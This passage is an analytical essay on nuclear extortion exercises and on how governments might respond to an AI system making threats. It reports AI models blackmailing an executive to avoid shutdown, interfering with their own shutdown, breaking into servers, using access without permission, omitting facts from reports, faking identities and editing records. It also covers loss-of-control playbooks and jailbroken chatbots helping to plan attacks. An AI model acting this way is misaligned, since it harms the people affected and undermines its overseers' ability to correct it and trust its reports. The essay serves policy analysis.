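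In the Seattle exercise, agencies produced conflicting predictions of where the radioactive material had gone, which made it harder to decide whom to protect. Duncan had seen something similar in 1986, when separate organisations worked on the same problem and reached different answers. The TOPOFF exercises were useful for consequence management, but the Seattle scenario began with the bomb exploding, so participants could not practise negotiating.

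The more recent Cobalt Magnet series, which NNSA leads, also focuses on protecting the public. The first exercise, in May 2022, simulated a radiological attack around Austin, Texas. Cobalt Magnet 25, held in Michigan in March 2025, is probably the latest if the series has kept to a three-year interval. NNSS's *NEST leads full-scale nuclear power plant exercise* reports that more than 3,000 participants from over 70 American and Canadian agencies responded to a simulated release from a fictional reactor. The exercise was far larger than Mirage Gold and involved many more outside agencies. But NNSS itself took part, and its attendance figures do not show how well anyone performed.

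Other exercises still rehearse the search for a device. The Intercept (2024) describes one in March 2024 in which the National Guard looked for a dirty bomb at a sports arena in Trenton, New Jersey. According to the article, the scenario's purely domestic terrorists were a departure from hundreds of exercises since 2001, although an exercise thirty years earlier had also featured such a group, the Patriots of National Unity. The Debrief's *Nuclear Incident Exercise Underway as Multi-Agency Effort Carries Out Training* reports on Prominent Hunt, in which the FBI and other agencies trained for several days around Schenectady, New York.

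### Which weaknesses have lasted

The government appears to have corrected several of the faults its exercises exposed. Equipment is now kept in more than a dozen cities, so one road accident could no longer disable the whole response. The rule that the FBI is responsible for making a device safe largely settles Duncan's question about who commands the area around it. Cobalt Magnet shows that planners now think they need outside agencies in their exercises, at least for a reactor accident.

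Communication problems have been more persistent. Players lacked secure links in 1986 and secure phones in 2001. Better equipment can fix that, but it would not necessarily have helped in New Orleans, where the players already had the drawings. Jessen noticed in 1986 that many NEST members passed on crucial information only by word of mouth and did not read the written reports. An organisation that depends on volunteers from several laboratories will probably always have some trouble getting a document to the one person who understands it.

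Senior officials have also been hard to keep involved in the exercises. According to Nelson and Campbell, the public-information controllers in Mighty Derringer had little success in getting the highest-level players to respond, though more than in earlier exercises. The State Department's players left after the assault in Montrev, before dealing with the fictional government's treatment of American reporters. Exercises therefore tend to test technicians more thoroughly than the people who would decide whether to evacuate or pay.

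### Whether anyone has rehearsed a long negotiation

None of these exercises is known to have included more than a few days of bargaining with an extortionist. Mighty Derringer, in which the FBI played the negotiations at full scale, probably came closest. But Smale says the Indianapolis exercise lasted four days, more than one of which came after the explosion, so the search, the talks and the assault had to fit into less than three days. Reed mentions hostage negotiations in the 1988 exercise but does not say how long they lasted.

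Even the short negotiation in the 1986 exercise exposed problems. The people playing the terrorists unexpectedly offered to use a camera and instruments to prove that they had a device. A real extortionist might well do the same, and officials would have to decide what proof to accept and whether examining it could reveal the device's location. Chambers thought these players might not have had enough background information to sustain consistent talks.

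The staff supporting the negotiations had to cover two separate sites and could not run both around the clock. When the command post "moved" to a safer place, nobody told them. Jessen called this lack of concern for their safety inexcusable. The lapse would also have endangered the negotiation, because an extortionist who asked for an answer would have been talking to people who did not know where their own commanders were.

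The government practised searching much more than negotiating, which is odd because planners originally expected long negotiations to give the searchers time. Gordon-Hagerty told Congress that NEST's slow, large deployments rested on the belief that an extortionist would allow several days to talk. According to Unredacted, the CIA also judged, in a memorandum written a few weeks before Mighty Derringer, that terrorists with a nuclear weapon would most likely use it as a bargaining chip and for publicity.

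A week-long negotiation would keep hundreds of searchers waiting at great expense, while an assault gives an exercise a definite end. But a few officials could practise the negotiation cheaply in a command-post exercise, without the searchers, provided that the person playing the extortionist was thoroughly briefed and someone with real authority over concessions stayed until the end.

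## How governments and researchers have begun to plan for a threat from an AI system

In the known American nuclear exercises, the terrorists have all been people. Since 2025, researchers have also asked officials to practice responding to AI systems acting on their own, partly because such systems have begun to do harmful things nobody told them to do.

A machine extortionist would be an AI system that makes a coercive threat in pursuit of its own aims, not on a person's instructions. A system has aims in this sense if its actions keep pushing towards some result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A criminal who has an AI system write his ransom notes is still an ordinary extortionist. He wants money and fears prison, and arresting him will usually end the threat.

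Criminals already use AI in this way. The Israeli news report *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית*, from Arutz Sheva, describes Russian hackers who stole about half a million files from a large company. They asked an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a series of steps, how much to demand. The agent estimated from the stolen accounts that the company could afford about $500,000, and it helped write the ransom message. The company replied that its experts put the cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000. The agent interpreted this as willingness to bargain and advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance.

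Gambit Security, which uncovered the case, said the agent had actively managed the extortion. But the hackers decided what to ask it and what to do with its advice. One of the firm's researchers recommended good backups, which help a company recover its files but cannot stop thieves from publishing them.

No public report seems to describe an AI system making an extortion threat for its own purposes outside a test, and none seems to describe an extortion case involving both AI and nuclear material.

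### What tests and incidents have shown

The closest thing to extortion by an AI system so far has appeared in simulations. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how 16 AI models would behave as employees of fictional companies. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that some "resorted to malicious insider behaviours", including blackmail. In one simulation, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive meant to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The highest blackmail rate Anthropic reported was 96 per cent of runs.

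Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to keep running, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. They do show that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it. The executive also faced a version of the enforcement problem, because the model would still know the secret even if the executive complied.

The real incidents of 2026 mostly involved breaking into computers, not threatening people. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 8 and 13 July. The agents were supposed to be doing a cybersecurity test in isolation, and no person had ordered the attack. They used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board to coordinate their work, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live server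 processes.

METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They made no demand, but the attack is relevant to extortion because hundreds of agents cooperated without a person directing them, and because OpenAI, their developer, was slow to recognise them. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It later admitted that there had been warning signs for weeks.

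In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a piece of software during a test. This is closer to extortion than breaking into a server, because the agent was trying to change what a person did, even if it made no explicit threat. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) also covers the institute's findings.

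Some AI agents have deceived officials or left important facts out of their reports. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Police who receive such a tip will naturally look first for a human author. In another case, an OpenAI agent spent test cryptocurrency, which had no real value, from an account it had no permission to use, then left the source of the funds out of its final report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that this happened on 26 June and that OpenAI did not discover it until 25 September, 91 days later.

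It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because most of the evidence comes from the companies, which can report only what they have noticed. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and it was still looking. Cross cites a survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals said an agent had taken unauthorised action in the past year. That figure includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and comes from a company that sells security products.

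### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The participants played the National Security Council's most senior members, meeting as a committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future.

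In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and American intelligence could not identify the attackers. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose goals were unknown, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

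Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Agreement among the groups is reasonable evidence of what people with different backgrounds would worry about, but much weaker evidence of what a real president's advisers would do.

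All four groups wanted to disconnect the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could, because it had no good list of which systems to unplug, and private companies, some of them foreign, made and ran most of the equipment. Players suggested building shutdown switches into machines, though some worried about security and civil rights. Players also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links that officials needed to organise any of this.

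In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

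### Why attribution became the central problem

The players could not settle on a response in the first half because the right one depended on who had attacked. If the attacker was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system, they needed China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly seek China's close cooperation while preparing to fight it.

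A simple calculation, which is not in the RAND report, shows how sure officials should be that China is responsible before they mobilise against it. Let *q* be the chance that China is responsible, *A* the harm from mobilising against China by mistake, and *B* the harm from cooperating with it by mistake. Cooperation is the better choice when *q* × *B* is less than (1 − *q*) × *A*, or when *q* is less than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If mobilising by mistake is four times as bad as cooperating by mistake, officials should cooperate unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that China is responsible. If they are 79 per cent sure, one more intelligence report could lead them to prepare for war instead of cooperating.

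The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI system within days, perhaps by borrowing experts from AI companies. The Hugging Face attack a year later supports the case for this ability, since the developer took a week to identify its own agents.

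Identifying a real attacker might be even harder than it was in the exercise. The players knew they were in a series about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, so they had a reason to suspect an AI system. Real officials would probably suspect a foreign government first. The players were also given the answer after a week, whereas a real attacker might keep leaving misleading evidence for much longer.

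The exercise was less useful as a rehearsal for extortion because the agents never communicated. Players said they needed to understand an AI system's motives and how to talk to it. Like the nuclear exercises, this one did not include a long negotiation.

RAND and its partners have since run similar exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, helped develop the exercises.

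### Preparing for loss of control

Most planning concerns loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This only partly overlaps with machine extortion, since a model might try to blackmail someone while its operator could still switch it off, or might escape control and never demand anything.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps at every stage of a response. Detection relied mainly on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. There were few independent checks, and a model might behave differently under test. Nobody had set a clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Ordinary cybersecurity tools might fail to contain an AI system that had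 gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills, protection for whistleblowers, and better tracking of the computing power that AI systems run on. They also wanted governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. A reporting rule seems the easiest of these to introduce, but it would not have helped with the cryptocurrency case before September, because OpenAI did not yet know about the case.

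Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to settle what "loss of control" means. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reviewed 130 works and identified 12 concrete scenarios, then compared how much harm each would do and how hard that harm would be to stop. It calls the mildest events "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control is damaging enough to be a national emergency but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. These distinctions help an official who hears that a company has "lost control" of an AI system judge whether to expect a broken website or a national emergency.

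Apollo recommends limiting where AI systems are used, what tools they have and what they are permitted to do. Companies can apply these limits now, before working out exactly how capable or trustworthy a model is. But Apollo expects competition to weaken the limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could start a disaster. For that stage, it recommends strong safeguards and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

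Apollo compares each change in such a world to another roll of the dice. If the chance of a disaster were 2 per cent a year, for example, the chance of at least one over 34 years would be about 50 per cent. This is a reason to delay the state of vulnerability, but disaster is not inevitable, because safeguards that improve fast enough could keep reducing the yearly chance.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to adapt the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven warning signs, including deception, manipulating people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour, but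 some models still did it.

The paper combines these signs into a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 3, several incidents in ordinary use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The paper takes no position on the current level but warns that by level 4, companies may already be using the systems on a large scale.

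The scale would have been awkward to apply a few months later to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company's computers. I think the harm to outsiders should count for more than whether the incident was called a test, which would put the summer of 2026 at level 3 or higher. A government using the scale would need to settle this in advance, because a developer has an interest in calling an incident a test.

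Gruetzemacher (2026) says very little research addresses what to do after humans lose control of an AI system. The paper proposes a two-part framework for containing and neutralising the system, and for preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the damage does not become catastrophic.

### Three extreme responses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways the United States might respond, alone and at short notice, if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, who helped to run Robot Insurgency, found serious problems with all three.

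The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the computers and power supplies the AI system needs. Vermeer doubts that it would damage enough of them, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and many modern devices have some protection. He estimates that each explosion would have a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulse would also cripple the communications and electricity that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might well mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

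Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no single switch for it. The United States might have most influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But many networks keep copies of the address records, so they would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Interfering with how networks route traffic would require control of many foreign companies. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables, and some traffic would still get through by other routes.

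Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose services they depend on.

Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about using AI against AI. One idea is "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive in each new one, and use up computing power, leaving less for the hostile system. The other is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the hostile system. The hunter would have an advantage if its owners could give it whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing power. But Vermeer suspects that a system independent enough to win might be too independent to control, which could leave the government facing two dangerous systems.

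He concludes that existing tools probably would not work, so prevention and advance planning with other countries matter much more. That is persuasive for the extreme case he chose, but most incidents would be smaller. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI system. Officials would probably want to try those measures first against an extortionist.

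### What governments have arranged

Governments have begun to put loss of control over AI systems into law. Apollo Research notes that the concept appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would involve the Department of Energy, NEST's parent department, in evaluating loss-of-control incidents. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition covers AI systems that resist shutdown and those that merely operate beyond their intended scope. A definition that broad would catch early warnings, but it could also produce more minor reports than officials could handle.

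An Australian case shows why governments need prompt reports of AI incidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public health spending broke into the government's Medicare statistics service and gained access to three other official systems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The service held aggregate figures, not individual patients' claims. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government, which criticised the delay, and a parliamentary inquiry followed.

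The breach caused little known harm, but the delay would have been disastrous in an extortion case. The man who stole uranium from the Wilmington plant in 1979 gave its managers three days to pay. If an AI system set a similar deadline, the government might need the developer's records within hours to learn which model was responsible and what else it had accessed. A legal duty to report quickly would help only if developers also detected incidents quickly.

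The United States and China have taken a step towards the back channel that the RAND players wanted. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to talks after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The American announcement, on 25 September, included a channel for AI incidents. A government could use it to say an attack came from an AI system, not from its own forces. The other side would still need a reason to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim.

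On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton's existing job should help with attribution because he oversees the agencies that would gather much of the evidence. But a director of national intelligence does not normally command FBI investigations or tell private companies to shut down their systems. He would presumably need further authority from the president or Congress to carry out the shutdowns that the RAND players recommended.

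## Which parts of the nuclear response would work against a machine extortionist

An AI system that threatened a city with a nuclear weapon might be bluffing, might have used payment, persuasion or deception to get people to build or plant one, or might have gained control of weapons that a state had already deployed. The message could read the same in all three cases, but the tools that governments developed for human extortionists would work very differently in each.

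No government is known to have used these tools against a machine extortionist, so we can only infer how well they would work from why they work against people. Radiation detectors pick up the radiation that plutonium gives off, which is the same whoever hid it. Watching a ransom drop works only if the extortionist has a body and wants cash.

A bluff is by far the easiest of the three for an AI system, which only has to send a message. Building a new weapon would require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which human extortionists have failed to get. Taking control of deployed weapons would probably also involve deceiving people, because military crews take part in launching them. Jenkins mentioned a human version of this in 1979, when he wrote that a faction of a disintegrating government might seize the country's nuclear weapons, or that plotters might threaten to use them in a coup.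 The weapons in such a case would certainly be real, but it would be unclear who controlled them.

### Whether to presume a hoax

Analysts presume a nuclear threat is a hoax mainly because bomb material is hard to get. An AI system could give its helpers expert advice, but they would still have to steal the material or buy it from a thief.

The best reason to doubt the presumption is that the record comes entirely from people. Analysts can use some 350 threats without a known device to estimate how rarely a letter-writer gets hold of a bomb, but they can infer little about a system that can break into computers and approach many possible helpers at once. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next human threat involves a real device at about 1 in 350, but for machine threats, which have no recorded cases, it gives an uninformative 1 in 2. Analysts would do better to start from the difficulty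 of getting the material.

An AI system can also threaten many places with almost no effort or expense. Suppose it tells 200 cities that it has hidden a bomb in one of them, and the chance that the bomb exists is 1 in 350. Each city's chance of having the bomb is then 1 in 70,000, well below the 1 in 5,000 at which a search was worth its cost in the earlier example. No single city would have good reason to search, although an explosion somewhere would be as likely as before. Jenkins thought a warning that gave a time but no place could cause great disruption by itself. The national government would have to assess such a threat as a whole and look for evidence that ruled cities in or out.

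If the system claims to control a state's existing weapons, officials can test the claim instead of presuming anything, because those weapons have known custodians who can check whether they still control them. This is probably the government's greatest advantage in that case, provided the custodians can check by hand rather than through computers that the system may have altered. The advantage is smaller if the weapons belong to another country, whose government might not know whether it still controls them or might not admit that it has lost control.

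### The three credibility tests

The best evidence of an extortionist's resolve is usually what they have already risked. The man who stole uranium at Wilmington had risked prison, which an AI system cannot do. It might risk being shut down, and some models have used blackmail in tests to avoid that, but a system with copies running elsewhere would risk much less.

Assessors would also have to stop treating bizarre demands as a sign that a threat is not credible. Jenkins presumed that a group with the resources to get a nuclear weapon would make rational demands, and that bizarre ones would come from disturbed individuals and tiny groups who lacked the means. An AI system might demand something no human extortionist would want, such as an end to its own retraining, and still be dangerous. The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may care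 little about territory and compete with people for information or for control of large parts of the internet.

The test of technical feasibility can still rule out designs that could not produce a nuclear explosion, whoever drew them. But assessors can now infer much less about the author from a sound design, because the author may have asked an AI system for help.

The test of practicality would work best against a machine extortionist. If the system is bluffing or has human helpers, assessors can still check whether any suitable material is missing and whether anyone could have moved it. The main difficulty is that practicality depends partly on who is making the threat. The helpers might not know one another, and perhaps none of them would look capable of carrying out the whole plan. If the threat involved deployed weapons, assessors would have to judge whether the extortionist could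 gain access to military command systems, so they would need specialists in those systems as well as bomb designers.

### Threats that people write with AI

Officials are far more likely to face a person using AI than an AI system with its own aims. In September 2026, someone phoned bomb threats to the airports of Málaga and Valencia in Spain. According to Israel National News' *The threat of AI*, security staff soon judged the Málaga call false, but the Valencia call set off emergency procedures and disrupted the airport. Police arrested two young men, one of them a minor, and accused them of using AI to disguise their voices and trying to extort money, though nobody paid.

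The suspects used more than voice software to disguise themselves. Telecinco's *Detenidos dos jóvenes por falsos avisos de bomba en aeropuertos españoles* (2026) reports that they had registered for an internet telephone service with a stranger's identity details and falsified the number shown on the recipient's phone. Police still found them within weeks. The case involved no nuclear claim, but it shows how easily people can use AI in an ordinary hoax.

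AI can also supply the technical content. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This does not show that the same chatbots would produce a working nuclear design, but a hoaxer needs only a description good enough to worry an assessor for a day.

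Bayes' theorem shows how much AI could weaken a drawing as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people with a real device would include a competent drawing, and 5 per cent of hoaxers could produce one. A competent drawing is then 18 times as likely to come from someone with a device, and it raises the probability of a real threat from 1 in 350 to about 5 per cent. If AI lets 60 per cent of hoaxers include such a drawing, the factor falls to 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 0.4 per cent. The more hoaxers can produce a competent drawing, the less it helps to identify a real threat. Assessors should therefore give less weight to anything a chatbot could have written and more to samples, serial numbers and missing material.

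A hoaxer might also pretend to be an AI system, which would make the threat more frightening and explain why there was nobody to negotiate with or arrest. The first well-publicised machine threat would probably inspire human imitators, as Jenkins expected nuclear threats to do. Officials could not expose these hoaxers with a test that only a machine could pass, because the hoaxers could give the test to an AI system.

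An AI model has already written as a human witness might. The false murder tip it sent to the Philadelphia police included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description". A sender's claim to be a person or a machine proves very little, but officials can start checking for missing material before they know which one wrote the message.

### Finding and arresting the sender

Language profiling depends on people having habits of speech that they barely notice. An AI system can write in many styles, and millions of people may use the same model. At best, the wording would suggest which model wrote the text, but a human hoaxer might have used that model too. This weakness applies in all three cases. Profiling could still work on human helpers, who would have written some messages themselves.

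A developer's records may identify the sender of a threat much better than word counts, from which Miron had to guess an author's background. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* describes a Florida woman who allegedly typed threats against a sheriff's office into Anthropic's Claude chatbot in September 2026. Anthropic's automatic system flagged the conversation, its staff reviewed it and contacted the police, and deputies detained her at home. The company apparently had enough information to lead deputies to her, but a sender who runs a model on their own equipment leaves no such record with a developer.

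A ransom drop works only if someone comes for the money. A bluffing AI system acting alone has nobody to send and may have no use for cash, and a system that controls deployed weapons would be even less likely to want it. If the system has human helpers, the drop may still work, and arresting them could be more valuable than arresting an ordinary hoaxer, because they might know where the weapon is.

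The helpers might not know whom they were working for. The agent that used false identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code, according to *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026). The institute had given the models internet access and relaxed their safeguards. It reported unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs, across 122 cybersecurity challenges.

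People who discover they are helping to place a nuclear bomb have a strong reason to go to the police. Jenkins thought the risk of betrayal restrained terrorist groups, and helpers who were paid or deceived would probably be less loyal than terrorists. Governments could exploit this serious weakness in any plan that needs human helpers by publicly offering a reward and lenient treatment to those who come forward.

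### Searching for a device and disabling it

Of all the parts of the nuclear response, the search depends least on who made the threat. If the system's helpers have placed a weapon in a city, NEST's detectors will work as well as they would against a human group, and will have the same trouble detecting the weapon from a distance. If the system is bluffing, finding nothing will be reassuring only if the search covered a few named buildings rather than a whole city. A search is pointless if the threat involves deployed weapons whose owner already knows where they are.

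The strongest objection is that an AI system could falsify, on a large scale, some of the information that guides the search. NEST has relied on informants, shipping records and letters that named a place. Liu and Gold report that the agent in the British test altered earlier records after someone challenged it. Investigators would therefore need to compare electronic records with evidence that is harder to alter remotely, such as paper files, witnesses and the cargo itself.

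Render-safe work also depends mainly on the device, so it should still apply to a weapon that human helpers have placed. The team would still have to find booby traps in an unfamiliar design. Losing trust in its communications would make the work harder, because the FBI's regional teams now depend on advice from distant laboratories. They would need another way to confirm that an instruction came from a weapons scientist, such as a familiar voice or a code agreed on beforehand.

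Deployed weapons are in some ways easier to disable, because their designers and crews know exactly how they work and the crews are already beside them. But a missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, and a system that really could launch one might not leave the crews enough time. Their best chance would be to cut the weapons off from the affected computers before any deadline, ideally as soon as they suspected an intrusion.

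### Secrecy and playing for time

Keeping a threat from the public would still discourage human copycats. Officials would find it harder to hide the investigation from an AI extortionist that had broken into government networks, though they could still meet in person and send notes by hand. An AI system could also publish its threat to millions of people within minutes, and the mayor could then no longer choose when to tell the city.

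If a system might control nuclear missiles, it could be very dangerous for a government to keep quiet. Other nuclear states might detect unusual activity and suspect an attack, so their leaders would need to know quickly. That danger outweighs the risk of encouraging copycats, and the new channel between the United States and China for AI incidents would be an obvious one to use first.

Governments stall because delay usually hurts the extortionist more than the government. People get tired, quarrel, make mistakes and lose their nerve, while the police keep searching. An AI system doesn't need sleep and can answer every message immediately. It could also set a very short deadline, because it wouldn't need time to collect cash. Goldstein cites Thomas Schelling's point that people make more errors when they have to decide faster.

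Delay still helps the government in some cases. If the system is bluffing, the deadline passes and nothing happens. If it has helpers, they can still get frightened. Investigators can also use the time to study the system more thoroughly than they could ever study an anonymous human. But the system may use the same hours to copy itself or recruit more people, so officials would need some idea of which side would gain more before asking for an extension.

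### Logs, data centres and copies

An AI system leaves records of what it has read, written and done, at least when it runs on a company's computers. These records could show whether it had contacted anyone about nuclear material or had only written a threatening message. Police rarely have such a complete account of a human extortionist's preparations.

Companies do not always look at these records in time. The Philadelphia tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. The website marked the tip as spam and never passed it on. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later and told the police 9 days after that, based on the dates in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.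 The contrast with the Florida case suggests that companies may watch for threats from customers more closely than they watch their own agents' routine work.

The government would also have to ask for the records, because it does not hold them. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise noted that officials would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about an AI system's behaviour. Logs are good evidence only if the AI system could not have edited them.

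AI systems also depend on data centres, which need electricity, cooling and staff. Cutting the power to the right building would stop a system that ran only there. Officials would need to know that no copy was running elsewhere, and that the shutdown would not trigger the threatened attack. Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside cities, so a military attack on them could endanger civilians. Switching off a building's power is much safer, but nearby hospitals and businesses might rely on the same computers.

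The most unusual advantage is that investigators might be able to test the extortionist's resolve by running a copy of it, which assessors have never been able to do with a human. If the developer still had the model, investigators could put it in a simulated version of the crisis hundreds of times and see how often it carried out its threat, made a concession or admitted that it was bluffing. If it carried out the threat in none of 1,000 independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate would be about 0.3 per cent.

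That figure is unreliable because the copy might recognise the test and behave better than the original. The copy would also lack anything the original had learned since the developer saved it, possibly including where the weapon was. Even the blackmail tests are an uncertain guide. Mawson reports that Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were all possible but unlikely to occur in the real world. Copies would probably be most useful for finding offers or instructions that make the system stop, which negotiators could then try on the original.

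### Bargaining with an AI system

Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 theory of war to a possible conflict between AI systems and humanity. In the theory, two sides want shares of the same resources, and fighting destroys some of those resources. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

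Goldstein concentrates on two explanations for why wars happen even if such a deal always exists. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

A disagreement has to be fairly large to rule out a deal. Suppose each side in the example thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 56 per cent of the original total from fighting, and no division can give both that much. If war destroys a share *d* of the total, a deal is possible only when one side's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the other side's estimate of that chance by no more than *d*/(1 − *d*). Goldstein does not calculate this limit, but it follows from the model. In the example, the limit is 25 percentage points, and the two sides' estimates are 40 points apart.

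In an extortion case, the dispute is mostly about whether the weapon exists and whether the government can stop it. The extortionist knows more about the weapon, but the government can't rely on its claim to have one because a bluffing system would claim the same. Goldstein argues that this problem is especially bad with AI because its abilities are hard to measure, its reasoning is hard to interpret and there is no history of such conflicts. Bluffs may therefore work better than usual. He also expects people to be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

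The government's access to logs and copies is a good reason to doubt part of Goldstein's pessimism about information. Officials may know more about a particular AI system than about a secretive terrorist group. Goldstein himself suggests that better measurement and research into how AI systems reason could make war less likely. His pessimism is more persuasive when the system has escaped from its developer and the government has no reliable copy to examine.

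Trust is the harder problem. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power, perhaps suddenly, so a government would fear that a bargain made today would not hold next year. The government would then have a reason to attack early, and an AI system that expected this would have a reason to act first. Some concessions would also shift the balance of power. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would give up the power that made the government willing to bargain. Letting the system improve itself, even a little, may make its next demand harder for the government to refuse.

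Computing power is a particularly bad ransom because it can make a machine extortionist more capable at once. Suppose an explosion would cost $10 billion, and conceding cuts its probability from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Conceding then saves $1.5 billion in expected loss. If the extra computing power also raises the chance of an equally costly attack later by 10 percentage points, that saving falls by $1 billion. Cash can also finance another attack, but it does not usually increase the extortionist's capabilities immediately.

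The enforcement problem therefore seems worse for most bargains with an AI system. The government cannot be sure that a system that surrenders has kept no copies of itself, much as it could not be sure that a terrorist group had handed over all its bombs. The system has no reason to believe a promise of safety, because the government could delete it once it gave up its weapon. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from peaceful trade. In principle, courts could then hold a government to its promise, but no government could set up such a legal system and prove that it works during a 24-hour crisis.

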